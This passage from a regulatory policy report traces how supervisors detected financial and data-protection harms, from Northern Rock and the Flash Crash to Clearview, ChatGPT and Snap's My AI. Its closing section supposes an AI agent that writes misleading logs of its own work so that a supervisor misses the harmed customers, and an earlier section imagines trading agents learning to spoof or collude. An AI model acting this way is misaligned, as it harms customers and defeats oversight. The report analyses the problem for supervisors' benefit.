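Black goes further and suggests that the FSA was "not principles based enough". Its rulebook still ran to several thousand pages. It did make heavy demands on firms under one principle, that they treat ordinary customers fairly. Firms had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff, and when they offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence, the FSA objected that people can be happy with a product that doesn't suit them. It never questioned the big banks' trading and funding this rigorously. Black's explanation is that London was competing with New York for international banking, and ministers and MPs wanted light supervision.

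This suggests the wording of the principles was not at fault, but it is a weaker defence of the system, because any method looks good if its failures are counted as failures to apply it. Standards that depend on a supervisor's judgement also depend on the supervisor's courage to act on it, which is hardest to maintain during a boom.

A fixed rule would have curbed Northern Rock's wholesale funding even if nobody at the FSA had understood why the rule mattered. The law barred building societies from relying on such funding as heavily as Northern Rock did, but the limit stopped applying to Northern Rock when it became a bank. Ford, who favours principles, accepts that some requirements, such as those on capital, may work best as fixed limits. But such limits help only with dangers that somebody has already thought of, and this one would not have affected the trading losses at other banks.

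### A mistake that everyone shared

In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported a growing recognition that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading credit risk among more investors. The Turner Review reprints the passage as an example of the conventional wisdom, which bankers, supervisors and many economists largely shared. Banks and regulators also both relied on value at risk, so a supervisor who checked a bank's figures with that method would have reached the same wrong answer as the bank.

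Other IMF reports called the growth of credit unsustainable, and the Bank of England and the FSA both issued warnings, so it isn't quite true that everyone was wrong. But nobody had the job of turning warnings into action. The Bank studied the whole financial system but did not use its analysis to restrain banks, while the FSA, which could give banks orders, looked mainly at one firm at a time. Paul Tucker of the Bank called this gap "underlap". The FSA's specialists were also busy with Basel II, which required extensive work on capital and drew attention away from the risk that banks would run out of cash.

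The shared theory and the gap between the two institutions therefore explain most of the failure to see the system-wide danger. Poor supervision explains most of what went wrong at Northern Rock, though the theory probably contributed, since a regulator that expects markets to discipline banks has little reason to visit a popular one. The use of principles explains the least, although it let the FSA trust managers for as long as it chose.

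### What changed

The FSA first responded by keeping its philosophy and repairing its procedures. In March 2008 its board reaffirmed "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation", according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock*. A year later Sants said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". By then the FSA had dropped the label but kept the principles.

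The new approach was "intensive supervision". The FSA hired 280 more staff and cut the longest gap between full reviews of important firms from three years to two. Supervisors were to question business models as well as procedures, compare banks with one another and demand far more detail about their access to cash. The FSA also began interviewing candidates for senior posts about their competence. Black records that by January 2010 it had held 332 interviews and rejected 25 people. The FSA also raised fines and pursued more senior individuals. Most of these changes would have helped with Northern Rock, and comparing firms might have revealed how unusual its funding was.

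The underlap took longer to address. The Turner Review leaned towards a joint committee of the Bank and the FSA. Parliament instead abolished the FSA in April 2013, divided its work between the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, and gave the Bank's Financial Policy Committee a legal duty to look for threats to the whole system, which today include AI. The committee can direct the two regulators to use certain powers, so it can act on a warning without first persuading another institution. It could still share a mistaken theory with the people it watches. To guard against that, Turner suggested inviting outside academics to argue against the conventional wisdom.

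## How did market regulators learn what trading algorithms could do?

In August 2007, the same week that Northern Rock's funding markets froze, a group of American hedge funds that used computers to choose shares lost heavily over three days. The overall stock market hardly moved, and some of the losses had reversed by Friday. That autumn, two MIT economists, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, argued that one large fund had probably sold in a hurry, which moved prices against rivals whose programs had chosen many of the same positions and led them to sell as well. They warned that hedge funds might be making the financial system riskier, but regulators wrote no new trading rules in response.

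The existing rules treated people and programs alike. The US Commodity Exchange Act banned anyone from manipulating the price of a futures contract, by any method, and exchanges had to keep trading orderly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforced the rules for futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforced those for shares.

Trading was meanwhile moving to computers. The E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, has traded only electronically since its launch in 1997. On one day in May 2010, almost a third of the trading in it came from sixteen accounts belonging to high-frequency traders. Their programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. The main automatic safeguard, introduced after the crash of 1987, was a set of circuit breakers that stopped all share trading if the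 market fell by at least 10 per cent.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American markets were already falling because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official account of what followed.

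The order was large, but Waddell & Reed had sold at least as much in one day during the previous year. That time it used manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it chose a program that sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in about 20 minutes.

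That method works if heavy trading means that plenty of people want to buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders buy some of them, soon try to resell them, and find few other buyers, so they trade the contracts back and forth among themselves. Volume doubles to 20,000 and the program now sells 1,800, although no new buyer has appeared. Something like this happened on 6 May, when high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just after 2.45 and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

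In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculate that the E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes and rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23. The fall ended when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading restarted.

Individual shares had a second crisis. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move. This was prudent for each firm, but because they paused together, hardly anyone was left to trade with. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes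 earlier. The Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points at one stage but ended the day down 348. Its worst fall was just under 10 per cent, so the circuit breakers from the 1980s never operated.

People noticed the crash without a supervisor's help, but explaining about half an hour of trading took nearly five months. The SEC and CFTC published preliminary findings after twelve days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*) and completed their full report on 30 September. Investigators had to combine records that arrived from many sources in different formats and at different speeds. Even then, the CME contested the report's conclusion, according to Morris (2016).

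Kirilenko and colleagues, all of whom had worked for the CFTC, could see which account was on each side of every E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price was about to move, these firms would buy or sell the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could. This brings the price change forward by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but it deepens the fall when the market is already dropping. The team wanted to measure how much this cost other traders, but the CFTC had ended academics' access to the data after the first results came out. Losing their help probably made the CFTC's job harder.

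### Why it took until 2015 to charge Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge how many people want to buy or sell.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes Sarao's method. In June 2009 he asked for help adding features to ordinary trading software, including a "cancel if close function". The resulting program placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the lowest price any seller was offering. Other traders could see these orders but had no reason to accept them while cheaper offers were available. Whenever the market price moved, the program moved the orders too. Traders who saw so many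 contracts for sale expected the price to drop, and some sold. Sarao also sold, then bought back at a lower price. He then switched the program off, bought more contracts, and sold them when the price recovered. His orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with 7 for other traders, and he cancelled over 99 per cent of his orders.

On the day of the Flash Crash, the program ran continuously for more than two hours, until 2.40 p.m. New York time. By then its orders nearly equalled all the visible offers to buy. Sarao made about $879,000 that day, according to the criminal complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015).

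The CME contacted Sarao about cancelled orders in March 2009, and told him in a letter dated 6 May 2010 that orders must be genuine, according to Business Insider's *The trader allegedly connected to the 2010 'Flash Crash' supposedly bragged about*. Sarao also complained to the CME more than 100 times about other traders' suspected manipulation and asked the FCA to ban the kind of trading he objected to, according to Business Insider's *The trader blamed for the 'flash crash' tried to blow the whistle*.

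Gaps in the law explain little of the delay. The CFTC charged Sarao under the old, technology-neutral ban on manipulation for his conduct before August 2011. That ban was hard to use because the CFTC had to show that he could move the price, meant to, and made it artificial. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the banking crisis, added a specific ban on spoofing, which took effect in July 2011. It requires proof that a trader meant to cancel an order before anyone accepted it, but no proof that the price moved. Intent is still hard to prove from trading records alone, because other traders also cancelled nearly half of their orders of a similar size. Sarao's emails to programmers were much better evidence of his intent.

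Lack of expertise explains more. Hagens Berman, the law firm that represented an anonymous whistleblower, credits its client with prompting the case. The firm has an interest in that account, but the account fits the rest of the story. City A.M.'s *Why the “flash crash” whistleblower is in line for millions* explains that the CFTC could by then offer whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collected, so somebody outside the agency had a reason to spend months going through market data. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* adds that officials were still fairly naive about spoofing when they arrested Sarao. He showed them how to recognise it, they reprogrammed their detection software, and prosecutors later charged more than a dozen others. The records of his orders had existed since 2009, but the officials had not known what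 pattern to search for.

How much Sarao contributed to the crash is disputed. The CFTC's head of enforcement called him "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance" that preceded it, in a Reuters report quoted in HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015). Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the market's orders millisecond by millisecond in *The Flash Crash* (2016) and thought it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash. They found that large orders as far from the current price as his had little or no connection with later price movements, and that the official explanation, a badly executed sale in a nervous market, fitted the data without him.

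The CFTC's own figures also count against a large role for Sarao, since he used the program on at least 442 trading days and the market crashed on one of them. His orders may still have contributed, because they might have mattered only when buyers were already scarce. In 2016 he admitted the CFTC's allegations in a settlement and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC, 2016). But he could admit to placing the orders without knowing how they affected the market. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, after prosecutors praised his cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

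### New rules, and Knight Capital

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved the first new safeguard, circuit breakers for single shares. These paused trading in any S&P 500 company for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent within the previous five. In September the SEC extended them to about a thousand companies. Regulators could introduce the breakers months before they finished explaining the crash, because a pause works the same way whatever caused the price to move.

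The SEC also adopted the market access rule in 2010. The rule, which took effect in 2011, requires brokers that send orders to exchanges to have controls over the financial and other risks of doing so, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes.

The rule's first serious test came on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a large American broker. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code and broke a function that it no longer intended to use but had left in the program that sent orders to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customers' orders set off the broken function. The program no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with billions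 of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to trade, and lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those coming in. Such a control should have caught the fault almost immediately. Knight's annual review had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering how the program itself might fail.

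In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The rule gave the SEC clear grounds to punish Knight, but it didn't prevent the loss or alert the SEC to the fault any earlier. A supervisor who had read Knight's review in July 2012 would have found a list of working controls.

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges and other central parts of the market to test their computer systems and report serious failures. In 2012, the SEC ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record that tracks every order in US shares and options from start to finish, to help with investigations like the one after the Flash Crash. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, a decade after the crash. It still does not cover futures, so it would not contain the E-mini orders of Waddell & Reed or Sarao.

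The EU went further in regulating the technology itself. Since January 2018 its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has had special rules for algorithmic trading, and the UK kept them after leaving the EU. They apply when a computer sets some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Firms must test their algorithms, cap the value and number of orders, and assess their own compliance every year.

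| Measure | Start | Neutral, or specific to a technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-share circuit breakers | 2010 | Neutral: triggered by any sharp price move |
| US market access rule | 2011 | Neutral: covers brokers however their customers trade |
| US spoofing ban | 2011 | Neutral: covers a trick that people can also perform by hand |
| Regulation SCI | 2015 | Specific: covers computer systems |
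| EU algorithmic trading rules | 2018 | Specific: cover orders that a computer helps to decide |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | 2020 | Neutral: records orders from people and programs |

Rules on limits and records could stay technology-neutral because a 10 per cent price fall looks the same whether a person or an algorithm causes it. Regulators named the technology when they wanted firms to test it, because firms had to know what to test.

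The five dates from the Northern Rock case look different here, and the two main failures need separate columns.

| Stage | Sudden crashes | Sarao's spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the practice | 1997: all-electronic E-mini trading begins | September 2008: earliest cancelled orders that the CME questioned |
| First warning | Autumn 2007: Khandani and Lo (public) | March 2009: the CME contacts Sarao (private) |
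| Regulator's recognition | May to September 2010: SEC and CFTC reports | February 2015 at the latest: criminal complaint |
| Serious harm | 6 May 2010 | From April 2010, according to the CFTC |
| Rule change | June 2010: first single-share circuit breakers | July 2011: spoofing ban takes effect |

For crashes, the detection delay was under five months, or about three years if the hedge funds' losses of August 2007 count as the first occurrence. Either way, regulators were far too slow to stop the crash, and an automatic five-second pause stopped it instead. For Sarao's spoofing, the delay was more than six years. The specific ban had been in force for over three and a half of those years before prosecutors filed a case against him, so the ban by itself did not expose him.

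### The latest reviews

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money, seven and a half years after its previous review. All ten had adequate controls for checking orders before they reached the market, and their self-assessments had generally improved since 2018. The weaknesses were mostly in understanding and testing. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Some firms tested against too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that bought algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests. Some also relied largely on checks after trading to detect market abuse, which could catch a program like Sarao's only after it had traded.

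The FCA made two of the firms formally attest to their progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review covered only ten firms and relied mainly on their documents and data and on meetings with them. It is decent evidence that trading firms now have the kind of controls Knight lacked, but weaker evidence about how those controls would perform in a crash.

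More recently, in May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London entered a wrong figure while selling a basket of shares, clicked past the warnings, and caused a brief crash in Nordic markets. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' controls with national regulators in 2024. In February 2026 it issued guidance that distinguishes warnings a trader may override from hard blocks, which a trader must not be able to bypass (ESMA, 2026). Under the guidance, firms need hard blocks even for orders from market makers. The guidance came almost four years after the crash and is not binding, though the rules it interprets are.

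The EU's algorithmic trading rules do not mention AI, but they already cover an AI system that chooses the price or timing of an order, even if a person has to approve the order first. ESMA says that retraining a machine-learning system may call for new tests, and warns that many small adjustments could add up to a large change that nobody has tested. The rules do not cover software that only suggests trades, as long as people decide the details of the order themselves. A hundred traders could therefore follow the same AI's suggestions, enter their orders by hand and all sell at once, without any of them engaging in algorithmic trading under the rules.

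### Does AI trading add anything new?

The Bank of England and the FCA run a consortium on AI with banks, technology companies and academics. At its February 2026 meeting, some members questioned whether AI posed market risks that algorithmic trading did not. Others replied that AI systems are less predictable and operate at greater scale, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

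The events of 2010 and 2012 support the sceptics on crashes. Neither involved AI. Waddell & Reed's program followed one crude instruction, and a cleverer program might have stopped selling. Knight's fault was a piece of old code. Speed and similar reactions were enough to cause trouble. The measures that limited the damage did not depend on understanding any particular program, so a cap on order size or a pause after a sharp fall should work on an AI agent too. Some warning signs should also still work. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the risk of another flash crash depended on the ratio of fast traders to slower investors who trade on what companies are worth, which a supervisor could track without reading any code.

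The sceptics' case is weaker on testing and proof. Knight's engineers could look for the faulty code, but tests only sample what an AI agent may do, and retraining can change its behaviour without anyone rewriting its instructions. Evidence of intent could also be scarcer. If an agent learned on its own that placing and cancelling large orders was profitable, there might be no email asking a programmer for that function. The CFTC would then struggle to enforce a ban that depends on what somebody meant to do. The same problem could arise if trading agents learned to keep prices high without any agreement.

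Most AI agents in finance will also work away from exchanges. The CME could halt the E-mini because every order in that market passed through its computers, and the exchanges could cancel absurd trades the same evening because they had records of all of them. Nobody handles and records all the dealings between thousands of savings agents and their banks. Stopping an agent may also do harm. Members of the consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shut down one faulty system and blocked payments across the financial system. Five seconds without E-mini trading cost investors very little, but if a company's payment agent stopped on payday, its staff could go without their wages.

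## How quickly did data protection authorities recognise practices the law had not named?

A data protection authority oversees almost every organisation that holds information about people, from Facebook to a village tennis club. Most of them need no permission before they start, and they don't send the authority a daily file of what they have done with the data. The authority therefore has nothing like a stock exchange's record of every order in its own market.

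The GDPR applies very widely because it defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name, a photograph of a face, a list of the pages somebody has liked, and a false statement about a real person in a chatbot's answer. General principles govern whatever an organisation does with the data. It must collect the data for specified purposes, take no more than it needs, and keep it accurate. The UK's Data Protection Act 1998 had a similar design. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), used it to fine Facebook, which was founded six years after Parliament passed the Act.

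The GDPR also requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, "in particular using new technologies". The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and say how it will address them. It normally keeps the assessment to itself, and must consult the authority before starting only if a high risk would remain after its precautions.

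This approach can catch new risks without naming any technology, but only if the organisation can recognise them. Reed and colleagues expect that to be much harder with autonomous AI.

### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. Around 300,000 people installed the app. Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people and shared at least part of it with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm active in the 2016 US presidential election, according to Tripwire's *ICO issues £500,000 fine to Facebook for Cambridge Analytica data scandal*.

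Any developer could read that Facebook apps had access to data about users' friends, and Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish authority about it in 2011. The ICO eventually found that from 2007 to 2014 Facebook had given developers this access without clear consent, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook fined £500,000 by UK information watchdog over Cambridge Analytica* (2018). Facebook's users, however, could not have known that a political consultancy had obtained the data.

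The Guardian reported the harvesting in December 2015. Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but, the ICO later found, did not properly follow up on the request. The ICO began investigating the political use of data in March 2017, according to SCL's *ICO intends to fine Facebook £500,000* (2018). The investigation focused on Facebook and Cambridge Analytica only from February 2018, when evidence about the app emerged, according to Verdict's *ICO issues Facebook fine*. A few weeks later, newspapers published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, and the affair became a worldwide scandal.

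So the main facts had been in the newspaper for more than two years. Wylie added documents and his own first-hand account, which made the story much harder to ignore.

In October 2018 the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998 and roughly what the company earned in six minutes. The ICO wrote that a higher penalty would have been reasonable without that limit, as quoted by the law firm Bird & Bird. According to SCL's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics*, the ICO would also have fined Cambridge Analytica if the company had not gone into administration.

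### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, copies pictures of faces from the public internet. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a photograph of a stranger and gets back matching pictures. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times revealed the business in January 2020, after a researcher came across the company in public records. By then the database held more than three billion images. Before her report, the police forces knew about the service but hardly anyone in the pictures did, so few of them could have complained.

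Once authorities knew about Clearview's practices, they had little trouble finding rules to apply, and none of them needed a law that mentioned facial recognition. The ICO opened an investigation in July 2020. The French authority issued a decision against the company in December 2021, and the Italian authority followed in February 2022. That May, the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice.

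The decision has been harder to uphold on appeal. The GDPR covers a company based abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. In October 2023 a tribunal accepted that Clearview's work met that test, but held that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and government agencies, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed the tribunal's ruling and held that serving foreign agencies did not put Clearview beyond the reach of UK law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

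Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days from 19 October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether work for foreign states is exempt (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies monitoring anyone and says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No judgment had appeared by early December, four and a half years after the fine was issued. Even if the ICO wins, the case is due to go back to the first tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the rules.

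### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office also pays childcare benefit. In 2013 it introduced a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. For part of the time, one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials could demand back a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The model caused only part of this, as officials also pursued groups of parents by hand, and the courts let them apply the law on an all-or-nothing basis until 2019.

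The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom had lost their homes.

Unlike the people in Clearview's database, these parents knew at once that something was wrong. They objected to the tax office and went to court one family at a time, and each case looked like a dispute with a suspected fraudster. The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, published a report on 232 of the families in August 2017. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. The Dutch data protection authority investigated after press reports. It concluded in July 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021.

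The tax office argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood model was at fault. Reed and colleagues report that the authority rejected this argument because an organisation that uses a system to make decisions is responsible for the results. The technology-neutral rules therefore worked as they should in assigning blame.

They did much less to help detect the practice. The parents complained for years, but to the body that had accused them, and none of them could see that nationality was a factor in the score. Anyone with the power to request the list of factors could have found this out quickly.

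### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and may have revealed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March it issued an urgent order temporarily restricting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there.

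The Garante's reasons for acting against ChatGPT were mostly ordinary data protection concerns. It suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data, had not told them about it, and did nothing to check users' ages. Its concern about false statements in ChatGPT's answers was more specific to AI. Reed and colleagues instead write that the Garante acted because ChatGPT was autonomously deciding to put personal data in its answers.

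On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month OpenAI had published an explanation of how it trained its models, provided forms for people who objected, and added an age check that relied on what users entered. People could send in requests about false statements, but OpenAI was still working out how to correct them.

A law that does not mention chatbots had therefore changed how ChatGPT operated within five months of its release. The Garante's order came 120 days after the launch and ten days after the bug. This was very quick for law enforcement, but it is weak evidence of early detection. ChatGPT was already one of the most famous products in the world, with an estimated 100 million users by the end of January, and the Garante had restricted another chatbot, Replika, in February. Training on personal data from the web was less visible, and the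 delay there was nearly three years if counted from May 2020, when OpenAI described its use of web text in a research paper on an earlier model, GPT-3.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in the EU answers chiefly to the authority of that country. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed the case over. The court examined only this one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so whether OpenAI broke the law remains undecided. The Cross-Border Data Forum (2026), which had questioned the size of the fine, thought the underlying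 findings difficult to contest.

Clearview and OpenAI have thus spent years arguing about who has jurisdiction over them. The definition of personal data was broad enough to cover each new technology, but the rules on jurisdiction were much easier to dispute.

### Who found the problem

| Stage | Cambridge Analytica | Clearview AI | Dutch benefits | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the practice | 2014: quiz app collects friends' data | About 2017: company starts copying faces | 2013: tax office introduces the risk model | November 2022: public launch |
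| First public warning | December 2015: The Guardian | January 2020: The New York Times | August 2017: National Ombudsman | March 2023 at the latest: press reports of the bug |
| Regulator's recognition | February 2018: ICO focuses on Facebook | July 2020: ICO opens an investigation | July 2020 at the latest: Dutch authority's findings | 30 March 2023: Garante's order |
| Serious harm | 2014: up to 87 million people lose control of their data | By January 2020: over three billion images in the database | 2014 at the latest: families lose benefits | 20 March 2023: the leak, which was fairly small |
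| Rule change | May 2018: GDPR takes effect, two years after its adoption | February 2025: EU AI Act bans untargeted scraping for face databases | July 2020: hardship clause in benefits law | None |

The detection delay was three to four years for Cambridge Analytica, about three years for Clearview, up to seven years for the Dutch tax office and four months for ChatGPT as a product. ChatGPT was the most novel of these technologies, but its delay was the shortest because anyone could try it at home. The delay was longest for the Dutch tax office's scoring model, which was fairly simple but used inside a government office.

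In all four cases the authority learned of the practice from outsiders. Reporters uncovered Clearview and were the first to describe the harvesting of Facebook data. Parents, an ombudsman and reporters exposed the tax office's practices. The Garante's inquiry also began with news reports. Cases become famous partly through press coverage, so these four probably overstate how much authorities depend on reporters. Problems that an authority finds on a routine visit and has fixed seldom make headlines. Still, if inspections or impact assessments were good at revealing large hidden practices, they should have revealed at least one of these.

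The authorities also differed in how quickly they acted on public warnings. The Garante acted within days of the news about the bug, while the ICO took about six months to act on Clearview. After The Guardian's 2015 report, more than a year passed before the ICO began even its general inquiry into political data. Earlier warnings would not have helped much in that case unless somebody at the ICO had the job of following them up.

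### Snap's My AI and the limits of impact assessments

An impact assessment is supposed to identify risks before they are reported in the news. The ICO's investigation of My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app Snapchat, is a good test of this because Snap wrote an assessment before the launch, whereas OpenAI first drafted one for ChatGPT nearly three months after release.

According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023, completed its first assessment on 24 February, and released My AI to paying subscribers three days later. In March it asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda, so it was not hiding the product. But the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after Snap gave the chatbot to all its UK users. When the ICO then asked for the assessment, Snap replied that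 it was a "live document" and declined to share it for the time being. The ICO had to issue a formal demand, and received complete copies of all four versions on 5 June, fourteen weeks after the launch.

Every version recorded that harm to users aged 13 to 17 was probable and significant, that the risk would remain high after Snap's precautions, and that Snap accepted that risk. Taken at face value, this obliged Snap to consult the ICO before releasing anything. Snap said its staff had judged the remaining risk to be medium, but someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody noticed in the next three versions. A senior executive gave the same account in a signed witness statement. The ICO accepted the explanation, but noted that such an important error had appeared in four versions despite a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

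In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of My AI before launching it, particularly the risks to children (ICO, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). It proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment. In November Snap wrote a fifth version, with much more on how a chatbot might lead people to share sensitive information. This satisfied the ICO, which closed the case in May 2024 and called it a "warning shot for industry" (ICO, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks*, 2024).

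The ICO's final decision in the case concerned the impact assessment and the duty to consult, and the ICO issued no enforcement order. Reed and colleagues cite the case to support the view that using AI without technical limits on its decisions breaches the law, but the decision doesn't go that far.

The assessment gave the ICO something specific to challenge before any child had reported harm, and the challenge made Snap think harder about teenagers. But it failed as an early warning. Either the high rating was correct and Snap ignored it, or it was a mistake and the document misdescribed the most important risk for three months without anyone at Snap reading it closely enough to notice. The chatbot stayed in use throughout the nine months Snap took to produce an adequate assessment.

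The law could require firms to send the authority their assessments of new technologies, whatever level of risk they record. The ICO could then have read Snap's assessment before the launch, though three days would hardly have been enough time. The authority would also soon have thousands of assessments, most of them of little importance.

### The ICO's work on AI agents

The ICO became the first data protection regulator to tackle AI agents when it published a report on them in January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. In the report, the ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use, and identifies several ways in which agents strain the existing principles.

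A firm must collect data for a specified purpose, for example, but users can ask a general assistant for anything. A firm must also take no more data than it needs, while an agent that chooses its own steps may open files that have little to do with the task. The agent may also infer sensitive facts that nobody gave it. A savings agent that reads a customer's bank payments could infer an illness from a clinic's bill or find out which trade union the customer belongs to. A personal assistant could hold all of this alongside the customer's emails and calendar, so a single leak would reveal much more than one from any of those services alone.

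This is useful foresight, and it comes earlier than the ICO's response to chatbots. The ICO has published reports on coming technologies since 2022. The first looked two to five years ahead, and the ICO lists health gadgets, connected devices, immersive technologies and decentralised finance among its subjects. The list does not mention chatbots, although ChatGPT came out that year.

But Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report on agents is not formal guidance. According to Reed and colleagues, as of July 2026 the ICO's guidance on AI still covered only systems from before generative AI. The ICO planned to consult during 2026 on new guidance about automated decisions. In the meantime, a company deploying an agent has to work out for itself what a good impact assessment would contain.

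In *AI'll get that* (2026), the ICO also promised to "actively monitor advancements" throughout the year and to work with developers. Its plans include workshops with industry, a sandbox for firms that want help with new products, and cooperation with other regulators. The ICO should learn a good deal from these about what agents can do and about the problems firms have already noticed. It is less likely to discover that an agent is collecting too much data, because the firm using the agent may not know, and the people whose data it collects will not attend the workshops.

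## Would a supervisor notice an AI agent that misleads the firm using it?

People at Snap wrote the assessments that misdescribed My AI's risks, and the ICO could ask them how it happened. But an AI agent often writes the record of its own work. For example, it may transfer money, log the transfer, and draft a manager's weekly summary. An outcome-focused supervisor relies on the firm's evidence, and if an agent has made that evidence misleading, an honest firm will unknowingly pass it on.

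An agent counts as deceptive here if it gives people a false picture while its own working contains the true one. A supervisor can apply this definition without knowing whether software can intend anything, but does need to know whether the errors in the agent's log are random. Suppose a savings agent serves 1,000 customers and harms 20 of them. If the log is wrong about a random 5 per cent of customers, someone who reads all of it will still find about 19 of the 20. If the log is wrong about exactly those 20, the reader will find none of them, even though the log is 98 per cent accurate instead of 95.

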